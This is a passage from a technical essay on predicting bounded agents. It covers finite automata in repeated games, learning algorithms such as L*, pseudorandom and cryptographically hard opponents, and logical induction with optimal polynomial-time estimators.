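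This argument depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5, a nine-state automaton could defect in round one, cooperate for eight rounds, then loop back to its first state and defect in round ten. It would score 31 against tit-for-tat, one more than by cooperating throughout.

Cooperation can also survive when the players have more than enough states to count the rounds. Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) allows very large bounds on the number of states. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis proved that cooperation is possible in equilibrium as long as the number of states is less than exponential in the number of rounds. Players can do this by making each other use up their states. For example, remembering an arbitrary signal of k moves takes 2^k states, so a signal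 that is short compared with the game can fill a very large automaton. A player that must remember the signal to avoid punishment then has no states left to count to the final round.

*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such arrangements are fragile because the pattern they require is so complex that it collapses under noise. A single mistaken move looks the same as a failure to remember the signal. Mutual tit-for-tat under a tight limit needs no such pattern, although a mistake there also sets off a run of retaliation.

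### The cost of computing a reply

A predictor that knows the target's automaton still has to work out its best response. This is easy for a single target in an endless game. The predictor can draw the target's states as points and its own possible moves as arrows between them, each labelled with a payoff. Its best plan is to reach the loop with the highest average payoff and stay there. Against tit-for-tat there are three simple loops. Always cooperating yields 3 a round, always defecting yields 1, and alternating yields 4 and 0 in turn, for an average of 2. For a target with n states, standard methods find the best loop in roughly 2n² steps, which is two million when n is 1,000.

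The problem becomes much harder with many automata. Itzhak Gilboa showed in 1988 that a player can compute a best response in polynomial time against any fixed number of opponents, but that the problem is NP-hard if the number of opponents can grow. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and no known algorithm solves one in polynomial time. In 1990 Ben-Porath found the same difficulty with a single opponent that picks its automaton at random from a long list. The player then has to track the state that each automaton on the list would be in, and thirty automata with ten states each have 10³⁰ joint states.

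### Learning the automaton

A predictor that does not know the automaton could look for one that fits what it has observed. Finding some automaton that fits is trivial, because one with enough states can store the whole record, but such an automaton does not help predict what happens in new situations. The natural choice is the smallest one that fits. E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding it is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, a 2018 survey by Albrecht and Stone, notes that the approximate version is also NP-complete. Using another kind of model does not avoid this difficulty in general, because predicting arbitrary automata from passive data is at least as hard as breaking certain encryption systems.

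Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) avoids this difficulty by letting the predictor ask two kinds of questions. In a membership query, the predictor asks what the target would do after a given sequence of the predictor's moves from the start of the game. In an equivalence query, the predictor asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it is not, receives a sequence of moves that shows the error.

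Suppose the target plays tit-for-two-tats, which cooperates (C) unless the other player defected (D) in both of the last two rounds.

1. The predictor asks for the target's opening move and for its next move after C and after D. All three answers are C, so it proposes a one-state automaton that always cooperates.
2. The equivalence query returns the sequence DD, after which the target defects.
3. The predictor adds D and DD to its list of histories. The target cooperates both at the start and after D, so these two histories look like the same state. But one more D leads to cooperation in the first case and defection in the second. They must be different states, and the predictor adds "after one more D" as a test for every history.
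4. It fills in the table below. The first three rows all differ, so the automaton has at least three states. Each of the other rows matches one of the first three, which shows where each move leads.

| Predictor's moves so far | Target's next move | Target's next move after one more D |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | C |
| D | C | D |
| DD | D | D |
| C | C | C |
| DC | C | C |
| DDC | C | C |
| DDD | D | D |

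The predictor proposes the three-state automaton, and a second equivalence query confirms it, after 11 membership queries in total. For a target with n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows polynomially with n and the length of the longest sequence that an equivalence query returns.

A player in an ordinary repeated game can make neither kind of query. It cannot restart the target before each question, and nobody can confirm its hypothesis. It can test a hypothesis by playing on, but it may miss an error that appears only after a sequence of moves it never tries.

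### Combination locks and grudges

A target that works like a combination lock shows how much this matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a target reads the predictor's moves in blocks of 20 and defects until one whole block matches a secret combination, then cooperates forever. It needs only 40 states: 20 for a block that is correct so far, 19 for one that has already gone wrong, and one for cooperating after a match.

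While the lock is closed, the target's behaviour doesn't show whether a block was nearly right. Each attempt rules out only one combination, so a predictor that can only play against the target may need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 attempts, or about 21 million rounds. At one round a second, that takes 243 days. Each extra step doubles the number of attempts but adds only two states to the target.

The predictor can easily store a 20-move combination and quickly work out the best response to any lock it considers, but it lacks the data to tell which lock it faces. With the target's source code, it could read the combination directly. L* also finds the combination quickly, but only because the answer to its first equivalence query reveals it. With membership queries alone, L* would have to try combinations one by one.

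A predictor can forecast correctly in every round without looking for the combination, by always defecting and expecting the target to do the same, unless the combination happens to be 20 defections. It earns 1 point a round, although it could earn 4 by opening the lock and then defecting. But half the moves in an average attempt to open the lock are cooperation, which earns nothing against a defector. On average the search takes about 10.5 million rounds and earns 5.2 million points less than always defecting, so it is worthwhile only if at least another 1.75 million rounds remain once the lock opens.

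The same lock would not hurt a predictor in matching pennies, because a closed lock that keeps showing tails would lose every round if the predictor also showed tails. A predictor's mistakes always appear as losses in that game, so Ben-Porath's method of trying one hypothesis after another works without any queries.

Against some targets, even a single experiment loses the predictor too many points. Grim trigger, a two-state strategy, cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. If the predictor always cooperates, grim trigger behaves like a target that cooperates unconditionally. The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every round, which earns 4 points a round, while the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate, which earns 3. The predictor can tell them apart only by defecting, and if the target is grim trigger, the predictor will earn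 at most 1 point a round from then on.

No strategy does as well as possible against both targets, whatever its memory or speed. A predictor that puts probability p on grim trigger expects a long-run payoff of 4 − 3p per round if it defects and 3 if it cooperates, so it should defect only if p is below one third. Its result depends on how good its initial beliefs were, and cooperating will never provide evidence to correct them.

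Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang called such strategies vengeful. In 1994 they introduced the grace period, an opening stretch of play in which exploration does not count against the player. A grace period does not shorten the search. Two grace rounds would be enough to tell grim trigger from an unconditional cooperator, but the 20-step lock would need up to 21 million. Albrecht and Stone list safe and efficient exploration among the open problems in modelling other agents.

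### Players ranked by the length of a repeating sequence

Li and Deng (2025), in *Will AI Trade?*, rank players by a measure related to the number of states. Each player commits in advance to an infinite sequence of actions that eventually repeats, and the player's level is the length of the repeating part. An automaton that receives no input always produces such a sequence. In the first version of the model, players cannot choose a repeating part shorter than their level, so a player at level 1,000 has to play a sequence that repeats every 1,000 rounds.

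They use matching pennies to show why small differences in length matter. Suppose one player repeats HT and the other repeats HTT. Over six rounds, each position in the first sequence meets each position in the second exactly once. Neither player can line up its moves with the other's, so each sequence works like a mixed strategy with the same proportions of heads and tails. The HT player wins when the coins match, which happens in half the rounds. If it always showed tails, it would win two thirds, a gain of 1/6. With longer sequences, both players can come closer to even odds, and the possible gain shrinks towards zero.

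If the lengths are equal, each position in one sequence is always played against the same position in the other. A player that knows the other's sequence can therefore choose the winning reply at each position and win every round. At least one player is winning no more than half the rounds, and that player can gain at least 1/2 by switching. No such pair of sequences is close to an equilibrium, however long they are.

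Li and Deng prove a general version of this for two players whose levels grow without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. Such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their levels always differ. If the levels keep coinciding, the players cannot do so in some games, including matching pennies.

The result changes if players may use shorter sequences than their level allows. In matching pennies, the player with the longer sequence can then switch to the other's length and win every round. If it was winning less than two thirds of the rounds, it gains more than 1/3. If it was winning at least two thirds, the other player can reverse all its own moves and gain at least 1/3. One of the players can therefore always gain at least 1/3, so not even an approximate equilibrium exists.

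These gains assume that a player choosing a new sequence already knows the other player's. Doubling the length is then enough for a decisive advantage in this model, because a player at level 2n can write the winning reply to any known sequence of length n twice. Ben-Porath's predictor needs exponentially more states because it must be chosen before the game starts and must work against every possible n-state target.

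The title's claim about trade also depends on an interpretation. Classic no-trade theorems in economics hold that rational agents who start with the same beliefs will not trade on private information alone. Li and Deng interpret an equilibrium as the absence of trade and a failure to reach one as continual adjustment, which they count as trade. But their model has no goods, prices or exchanges, and its players never adjust anything once play begins.

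Li and Deng defend fixed sequences by pointing out that a large language model's weights do not change while it is in use. Their argument fits a model that receives no information about the other player's moves. But if the model's input includes those moves, its actions can depend on them even though its weights stay the same, and an automaton that reads the other player's moves would describe it better.

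## An opponent that chooses pseudorandomly

An automaton can protect itself in matching pennies by repeating a random pattern, but it needs one coin toss for every round of the pattern. Its opponent fails only because it lacks memory. A target that runs a program needs far fewer tosses, because it can use 128 secret bits to compute more moves than anyone could ever play. Even an opponent with plenty of memory and exactly the right model class will then, as far as anyone knows, win only about half the rounds.

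### Matching pennies against a secret key

Suppose the target tosses a coin 128 times before the game and keeps the results as its key. In round t it uses the key to encrypt the number t with a cipher such as AES, which outputs 128 bits. It shows heads if the last bit is 1 and tails if it is 0. An ordinary processor can compute each move in well under a microsecond. The predictor knows everything about this procedure except the key, so its model class contains 2¹²⁸ hypotheses, one for each possible key, including the correct one.

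An observer needs little data to identify the right key. If the cipher works as intended, a wrong key matches the opponent's move about half the time, so each observed move eliminates about half of the remaining wrong keys. After 128 moves, one wrong key remains on average. After 148 moves, the chance that any wrong key remains is about one in a million.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, show how well a predictor with unlimited computing power can do. It lists every key, crosses out those that do not fit the moves so far, and bets on the move that most of the remaining keys would produce. Suppose a fraction p of the remaining keys, at least half, would produce that move. The predictor then loses the round with probability 1 − p. On average the round also gives it

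−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about the key, which is never less than 2(1 − p). There are only 128 bits to learn, so the predictor loses at most 64 rounds on average, however long the game lasts. In a game of 1,000 rounds it wins at least 93.6% of them.

No real predictor can list 2¹²⁸ keys, which is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Observing more moves would not shorten this search, because 150 moves already contain nearly all the information about the key. If the predictor could find the right hypothesis, it could run it as quickly as the target does. The combination lock in the prisoner's dilemma was different, because a closed lock gave the predictor almost no data.

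The predictor already has the program, so it needs only the key to compute every future move. The key could leak on its own or in source code that has it written in. Even part of the key can be enough. If 88 of the 128 bits leak, about 1.1 trillion candidates remain, and a machine that tests a billion a second can try them all in 18 minutes. A carelessly chosen key can also be found by search. If the target derives its key from the time of day in milliseconds, there are only 86.4 million candidates, and the same machine can test them all in less than a tenth of a second.

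### Pseudorandom generators and functions

A pseudorandom generator is a deterministic polynomial-time program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from coin tosses. A test is any program that reads a string and outputs yes or no, and its probability of outputting yes must be almost the same for the generator's n-bit output as for n truly random bits. For every constant c, the difference must be smaller than 1/nᶜ once n is large enough.

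This definition covers seeds whose length grows with n, so it doesn't apply to a key fixed at 128 bits. People trust a particular cipher because attempts to break it have failed.

A sequence can look random and still fail an efficient test. Suppose the target starts with 128 secret bits and computes each new bit by adding a secret subset of the previous 128 bits modulo 2. With a well-chosen subset, the sequence takes about 3.4 × 10³⁸ rounds to repeat and contains almost equal numbers of heads and tails. But because the target follows a parity rule without noise, a predictor can work out the rule from the first 256 moves by Gaussian elimination.

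A generator produces a single sequence, but in most games the target has to respond to what the other player does. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983; journal version 1986) solved this problem with pseudorandom functions. Such a function has a short secret key and gives a random-looking response to every possible input of a given length. By definition, no polynomial-time tester can distinguish it from a truly random function, even if the tester chooses the inputs and sees the responses.

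The construction uses a generator that doubles the length of its seed:

1. Feed the key into the generator and split the output into a left and a right half.
2. Keep the left half if the first bit of the input is 0, and the right half if it is 1.
3. Feed that half into the generator and repeat with the next bit of the input.

For the input 101, this means keeping the right half, then the left, then the right. A 128-bit input takes 128 doublings, although there are 2¹²⁸ possible responses.

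If the target feeds the whole history of play into such a function, the predictor can experiment by steering the game into any situation, but what it sees there does not help it predict the target's move in any other situation. The L* algorithm for learning automata therefore has no counterpart for these targets.

### Why unpredictable and random-looking mean the same

Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali originally defined generators by a narrower standard, requiring only that no efficient program that has seen the bits so far can predict the next one noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao showed that any generator meeting this standard also passes every other efficient test (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015, *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*).

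One direction is easy to prove, because a program that predicts the next bit can be used as a test. The test runs the program on the string up to a certain point and outputs yes if the program predicts the next bit correctly. It outputs yes half the time on coin tosses and more often on a predictable sequence.

For the other direction, suppose a test accepts 60% of a generator's 1,000-bit outputs but only 50% of truly random strings. We can form mixed strings by taking the first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 60%, so at least one of the 1,000 steps must raise it by 0.01 percentage points or more.

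Suppose the 400th step does so. To predict the generator's 400th bit from the first 399, a predictor guesses that bit at random, fills in the remaining 600 with coin tosses and runs the test. If the test outputs yes, the predictor keeps its guess, and otherwise it switches. The test outputs yes slightly more often when the guess is right, so the predictor is correct at least 50.01% of the time. In general, a test with advantage ε on n bits gives a predictor with advantage ε/n. If ε is at least some fixed power of 1/n, then so is ε/n, so the generator would also fail Blum and Micali's standard.

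The same reasoning applies to matching pennies. A player that wins noticeably more than half its rounds against a generator must predict some round noticeably better than chance, so the player serves as a test that the generator fails. Budinich and Fortnow conclude that no polynomial-time player can gain more than a negligible amount per round. The best feasible forecast is therefore even odds, although a predictor that knew the key could forecast every move with certainty.

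### The assumption behind it

All of this assumes that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. If someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no polynomial-time program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, and the noisy parity problem may provide another. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

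Budinich and Fortnow describe a generator based on a one-way function h that gives a different n-bit output for every n-bit input. The target picks two secret strings, x and y, and computes h(x), h(h(x)) and so on, once for each round it will play. It uses these strings in reverse order. In each round, y selects some of the bits of the current string, and the target shows heads if an odd number of them are 1. A predictor that learned y and the whole current string could recompute every earlier move by applying h, but to find the next string it would have to invert h. A theorem by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin shows that even guessing the next move noticeably better than chance would be enough to invert h.

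None of this would work if P = NP, that is, if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve. Checking whether a key fits 150 observed moves takes a fraction of a millisecond, so the predictor could quickly find out whether any key starting with 0 fits. It could then recover the whole key with 128 such questions, settling one bit at a time. "Quickly" here means in polynomial time, which can still be impractically slow if the exponent is large.

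Most researchers believe that P ≠ NP, but proving it would not be enough to show that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP would mean only that some instances of certain problems are hard, whereas a target that picks its key at random needs nearly all instances to be hard.

Pseudorandom functions help explain why such questions remain open. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* lists barriers to proving limits on computation among the applications of these functions. Many known proofs that a function is hard to compute use a property that random functions have and easily computed functions lack. If a program could check for that property efficiently, it could also distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which is impossible if one-way functions are hard enough to invert.

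### Simple rules that are hard to learn

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) shows that several classes of targets with simpler rules than a cipher are not always learnable, if certain encryption methods are secure.

Their main example uses RSA encryption. A small version works with 33 = 3 × 11. Encrypting a number means cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 33, so 4 becomes 31. Raising 31 to the seventh power and taking the remainder gives 4 again. Anyone who knows the factors 3 and 11 can easily work out that the decrypting exponent is 7. In real use, the factors have hundreds of digits and only their product is public.

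Suppose a target receives an encrypted number and responds "even" or "odd" according to the original. It responds "even" to 31, for example, because 31 is the encrypted form of an even number. The predictor can produce any number of examples by choosing numbers and encrypting them. But if it could predict the response to new encrypted numbers even slightly better than chance, it could use those predictions to decrypt whole messages.

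Kearns and Valiant then make the target's work easier by including in each input the encrypted number's first, second, fourth and higher powers, which anyone can compute. In the example these begin with 31, 4 and 16. Since 7 = 1 + 2 + 4, the target only has to multiply those three to get 1,984 and take the remainder, 4. A small logical formula can do this even for large numbers. The result also holds for small finite automata and for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers, which Kearns and Valiant describe as simplified neural networks.

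Some earlier hardness results depended on the form of the predictor's hypotheses. Suppose a target acts if A and B are both present, or if C and D are both present. Finding a rule of this form that fits the data is NP-hard in general. But the same rule can be written as "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". A predictor can start with every either-or condition on the features and cross out those that fail when the target acts. For 100 features there are about 20,000 conditions to check, so allowing this larger class of hypotheses makes the target easy to learn. Kearns and Valiant's result rules out this workaround for their classes, because it covers every form of hypothesis that a predictor can evaluate in polynomial time.

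Being able to ask questions helps with automata, as L* shows, but not with every class. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Michael Kharitonov, shows that under the same cryptographic assumptions, choosing inputs does not make logical formulas or threshold circuits predictable. A large quantum computer could break all of these assumptions by factoring numbers quickly, but it would not break every pseudorandom generator, because generators can be built from any one-way function.

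### How much randomness a repeated game needs

Pseudorandomness also changes which strategies form an equilibrium. With unlimited computing power, the only equilibrium in n rounds of matching pennies requires each player to toss n coins. With fewer tosses, the players can only approximate an equilibrium. Suppose each player has 900 tosses for 1,000 rounds, gaining 1 for each round won and losing 1 for each round lost. They can play at random for 900 rounds, then one can always show heads while the other alternates between heads and tails. Either player could gain up to 0.1 per round on average by changing strategy, and Budinich and Fortnow prove that no pair of strategies with so few tosses comes closer to equilibrium.

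If both players are limited to polynomial time and one-way functions exist, each can use a pseudorandom generator with a short seed instead, and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by switching strategies. Budinich and Fortnow show the converse, that one-way functions exist if such equilibria exist for short seeds.

Under a further assumption, the seed can be so short that an opponent could try every seed in polynomial time. The target must then spend more time computing its moves than the opponent has for predicting them.

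Hubáček and colleagues extend the need for randomness to all two-player zero-sum games that have no equilibrium without it. They show that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient opponent can exploit any player whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. In matching pennies, a player who is even one bit short can be exploited. The guaranteed gain may be tiny, however, because the opponent plays at random until it can predict one move, bets on that move and then returns to random play. Whether an efficient opponent can always gain a fixed amount per round remained an open problem.

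In other games, players need very little randomness because they can threaten one another. Hubáček and colleagues add two options, cooperating and punishing, to matching pennies. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and a player who defects from it gets at most 6. The other player can then punish, which holds the defector to at most −3 in every later round. In equilibrium, both players cooperate until the last round and toss a coin only then. A player who defects one round earlier gains 3 but loses 3 in the final round, where the coin tosses would have averaged zero.

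Threats do not work this way in a zero-sum game, because no punishment can push a player below its equilibrium payoff. *Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (2023) identifies exactly which games have equilibria that need only a fixed amount of randomness, regardless of the number of rounds. In all other games, the amount needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Cryptography also lets players coordinate in secret. Suppose two players win a round if their coins match and a third player fails to guess which side they show. If the two toss separately, they win at most a quarter of the rounds against a third player who knows their strategies. If they share a secret key, they can show the same pseudorandom side every time and win half. Public-key encryption lets them agree on the key even if the third player hears every message they exchange.

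In a correlated equilibrium, a trusted mediator chooses everyone's moves at random and privately tells each player their own, and nobody gains by choosing a different move. Olivier Gossner proved in 1998 that in infinitely repeated games, players with limited computing power and access to cryptography can reproduce any such equilibrium through public messages alone, without a mediator.

*The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) uses a similar assumption to make equilibria easier to find. Earlier work had suggested that finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game is intractable. The paper shows that finding one takes only polynomial time if the players are also limited to polynomial time, can remember earlier computations and have public-key encryption.

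### Agents with nothing to hide

Kearns and Valiant show that no efficient method can learn every small automaton, but their hard cases are built from encryption schemes, and ordinary agents presumably do not choose their actions with a cipher. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that tit-for-tat or a commuter is hard to predict. With only 16 bits of memory, Shannon's machine predicted people well enough to beat them.

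In the comments on *more on predicting agents*, one reader argued that agents made by humans are often predictable because their makers had a specific goal. Another said that education also makes people more predictable. A child who is asked what 2 + 2 is may answer "green", but an adult will say 4.

This objection applies to results about the hardest member of a class, such as Kearns and Valiant's theorem and the NP-hardness of finding the smallest automaton that fits the data. It doesn't apply to the target with a secret key, which is hard to predict for almost every key it could pick. Such a target is also easy to build, so an agent that normally has nothing to hide can become unpredictable as soon as someone starts to exploit it.

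Agents usually avoid choosing pseudorandomly because it would make them worse off. Matching pennies is an exception, since heads and tails are equally good against an opponent that cannot predict the choice. But a driver who uses a secret key to choose between a 20-minute route and a 40-minute one wastes ten minutes a trip on average. Drivers therefore usually take the faster route, and someone who knows the destination and the travel times can usually predict the choice without knowing anything about how the driver makes it.

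Some agents are unpredictable without meaning to be. A company that compares two versions of a web page may assign visitors by scrambling their account numbers with a secret key, to get two similar groups. An outsider cannot tell which version a new visitor will see, but can predict that about half of all visitors will see each.

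## A computation too long for the predictor to run

A target can be hard to predict even when the predictor has its full source code and knows every input, because the program may take far longer to run than the predictor can wait. Sometimes there is a shortcut. A program that adds the numbers from 1 to a trillion one at a time, at a billion a second, takes about 17 minutes, while a formula gives the total at once. But the time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations have no such shortcut.

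A target in matching pennies could compute digit number 10ⁿ of π in round n and show heads only if the digit is a 7. At a billion digits a second, reaching the digit for round 20 would take about 3,200 years. The predictor has no machine fast enough for this, even if the target does, and nobody knows a quick way to find such a digit. But all ten digits seem to be equally common in π, so the predictor can forecast a 10% chance of heads, show tails in every round and expect to win nine rounds in ten.

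### Probabilities for facts that are already fixed

A predictor can reasonably give a 10% chance to something that is already either true or false if it does not know which. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish two reasons for being unsure what a program will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that the predictor did not see, which no amount of thinking will reveal, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, which the predictor could work out by thinking for long enough.

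Ordinary probability theory can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. Under its rules, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, anything implies a true statement. So if the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, and a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. To follow the rules, the reasoner would have to finish the computation first.

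Acting only on proof avoids this problem but wastes information. FairBot, a program from the game theory of agents that read each other's code, cooperates only if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that such a program, with a fixed limit on its search, distinguishes only between finding the proof and not finding it. The paper offers logical induction as one way to assign intermediate probabilities.

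If a target tosses a biased coin, one can compare a forecast with the true probability. For a computation, the true probability is 0 or 1, and the predictor cannot find out which in time, so one has to compare its forecasts with what others could achieve in limited time. The test in logical induction is whether anyone with limited computing time could make money by betting against the forecasts. In the theory of optimal estimators, it is whether any program with limited time would make smaller errors on average.

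### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant's method assigns probabilities to all statements in a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers), and revises them every day. These statements include claims like "this program outputs 0 on input 7", so they cover a target's future moves. Each probability serves as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%.

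Alongside the market, a slow process proves theorems. By day n, for example, it might have proved every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. Each trader is a program that places an order every day, and the time it takes to produce the order can grow only polynomially with n. An order gives the number of shares to buy or sell at each possible set of prices.

Some shares pay out only after centuries and others never do, so the value of a trader's holdings is usually uncertain. The method therefore values them under every assignment of true and false that fits the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within a fixed limit under all of these assignments, but its possible gains have no upper limit.

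Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50 and gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose there is a proof that at least one of A and B is true, and a share in A costs 20 cents and a share in B costs 30. The trader can then buy one of each for 50 cents, and the pair is worth at least $1.

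A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This criterion is a weaker version of the requirement in an old argument for the laws of probability, which says that a bookmaker can sell anyone who breaks those laws a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A bookmaker can also do this to a customer who doesn't know a theorem that the bookmaker knows, so the original argument requires the customer to know every theorem as well. Garrabrant and colleagues remove that requirement by limiting the bookmakers to polynomial time.

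### How the market sets its prices

The market receives the traders' orders before it sets the day's prices. Suppose that at price p one trader would buy 3 × (0.9 − p) shares of a statement and another would buy 0.5 − p, where a negative number means selling. At $0.80, the first buys 0.3 shares and the second sells 0.3. Their orders cancel out, so the market loses nothing whether the statement is true or false. If the traders want to buy at every price below $1, the market charges $1, and no buyer can gain at that price.

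Such prices exist only because orders have to change continuously with the price. Suppose a trader bought one share of the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" whenever the price was below 50 cents, and sold one otherwise. It would have an order open at every price. If its order must vary continuously, the order must be zero at some price. With many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a suitable set of prices.

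To protect itself against every polynomial-time trader, the market combines them into one:

1. List every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and stop any program that exceeds its limit. This list contains every polynomial-time trader.
2. On day n, take the first n traders. Give each one a version with a loss limit of $1, another with $2, and so on.
3. Scale down the orders of trader k with loss limit b by a factor of 2^(k+b) and add all the orders together.
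4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.

The combined trader therefore gains less than $1 over all days. If any single trader could exploit the market, its scaled-down gains would still grow without limit, while the others together could lose at most $2. The combined trader would then eventually gain more than $1, which is impossible.

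### Patterns the market picks up

Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no proof of this for all inputs at once. Running the program on input n proves it for that input, but this may take centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the day-n price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" approaches $1 as n grows, however slow the program is. If that price were below 99 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could repeatedly buy one share, wait for the proof and make at least a cent of profit, without ever risking more than a dollar.

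A predictor can therefore learn, without running the target, which moves the target never makes. The prices of the three outputs also come to total $1, even while nobody can tell which is right. If the output is always 0 when the input fails a quick check, the prices come to reflect that too.

The price of the general claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, may reach $1 on some days, but it eventually settles below $1 because the claim has no proof. Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because no computable method can be consistent in the limit and also become certain of every true general claim by seeing all its instances. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) presents further results on the limits of computable inductive logics.

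The results also soften the limit that the halting problem sets for a predictor with the source code. If a list of programs can be generated quickly and all of them halt, the price of "program n halts" on day n approaches $1. If the list instead contains only programs that never halt, the price of "program n halts within 2ⁿ steps" on day n approaches $0, even when no proof exists that they run forever. The same is true for any other computable time limit.

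Garrabrant and colleagues use digits far along in π as their example of a pattern that is only statistical. Statement n is that digit number Ack(n, n) of π is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function. As Ack is usually defined, Ack(n, n) is 3, 7 and 61 for n = 1, 2 and 3, and for n = 4 it has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. The statements are easy to write down, but nobody will ever compute the digit of π for n = 4.

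The price of statement n on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows, provided that the sequence looks random to the traders. A sequence looks random to them if no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of days on which sevens are more or less common than one in ten. If the price kept returning to 5 cents, a trader could buy on those days and collect 10 cents a share on average. Nobody has proved that the digits of π meet this condition, so the 10% forecast rests on an assumption, as does the claim that a cipher's output looks random. When the slow process reaches a digit, the price of the statement about that digit moves to zero or $1.

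### Guarantees without a deadline

None of these results gives a date by which the prices become accurate. It could be day 100 or day 10¹⁰⁰, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general method can compute the date. Suppose a program could take any statement and any price below $1 and give a day after which the statement must stay above that price if it is a theorem. The price of a statement that is not a theorem settles below $1, so for some choice of price, the statement would be trading below it after the given day. Checking for such violations while also searching for a proof would then determine whether any given statement is provable, which no program can do.

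Changing the prices on a finite number of days also doesn't affect whether a market meets the criterion. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on all of the first million days, and the market would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a predictor's forecast for round 20.

The market is also slow. It searches for prices by trying one combination after another, and just 20 statements priced in whole cents have about 10⁴⁰ combinations. The market can predict results before they are proved when time is measured in its own days, but a day's prices may take longer to compute than the target takes to run. Using the market is faster than running the target only if the target's running time grows even faster than the market's, as in the Ackermann example. Limiting the traders to n² steps would reduce the market's computation, but it would then miss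 patterns that take longer to find.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists two things that their theory lacks and that a useful theory of limited reasoners would need: upper limits on what such a reasoner can do, and estimates of how much computation it needs for a given task.

Even good forecasts may look bad for long stretches. Suppose an agent moves in blocks of 1, 10, 100 and more rounds, and each block is all heads or all tails depending on whether a particular digit of π, too far out for the predictor to compute, is even or odd. A predictor that has to forecast each block in advance should assign heads a probability of 50% every time, even though it may then see a billion heads in a row. Logical inductors are guaranteed to have no lasting bias only where the frequencies of outcomes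 converge, or where an efficient program can work out earlier answers before the next forecast is due.

### Estimators that no quick program can improve

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) starts with a bet on whether the number on a passing car's plate, 7614829, is prime. A friend offers odds of ten to one that it is not. About one in 16 numbers of this size is prime. This one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24% (Kosoy rounds intermediate steps and gets 22%). That is high enough to make the bet worth taking at those odds. Ruling out 7, 11 and 13 as well would raise the estimate to 33%, although the number is actually 271 × 28,099.

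An estimation problem in this theory consists of a question about an input, such as "is it prime?", and a probability distribution over inputs for each size k. An estimator is a program that takes k and an input and returns a number in polynomial time. Its error is the average of (estimate − answer)², where the answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The estimator is optimal if no other polynomial-time program has an error smaller by more than a negligible amount.

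Such an estimator's mistakes have no pattern that a quick program can detect. Suppose a quick program S outputs a number between −1 and 1 for each input, and the average of (estimate − answer) × S is c. Subtracting c × S from every estimate then lowers the average squared error by at least c². If no correction can lower the error by more than ε, then |c| is at most √ε.

For example, suppose an estimator always says 10%, but the answer is yes for 12% of even inputs and 8% of odd ones. Let S be −1 for even inputs and 1 for odd ones, which gives c = 0.02. The corrected estimates are 12% and 8%, and if even and odd inputs are equally common, the error falls from 0.09 to 0.0896. Kosoy shows that optimal estimators are also well calibrated under some conditions. Among inputs with estimates between 20% and 30%, the answer is yes about 20% to 30% of the time, as long as such inputs are not too rare.

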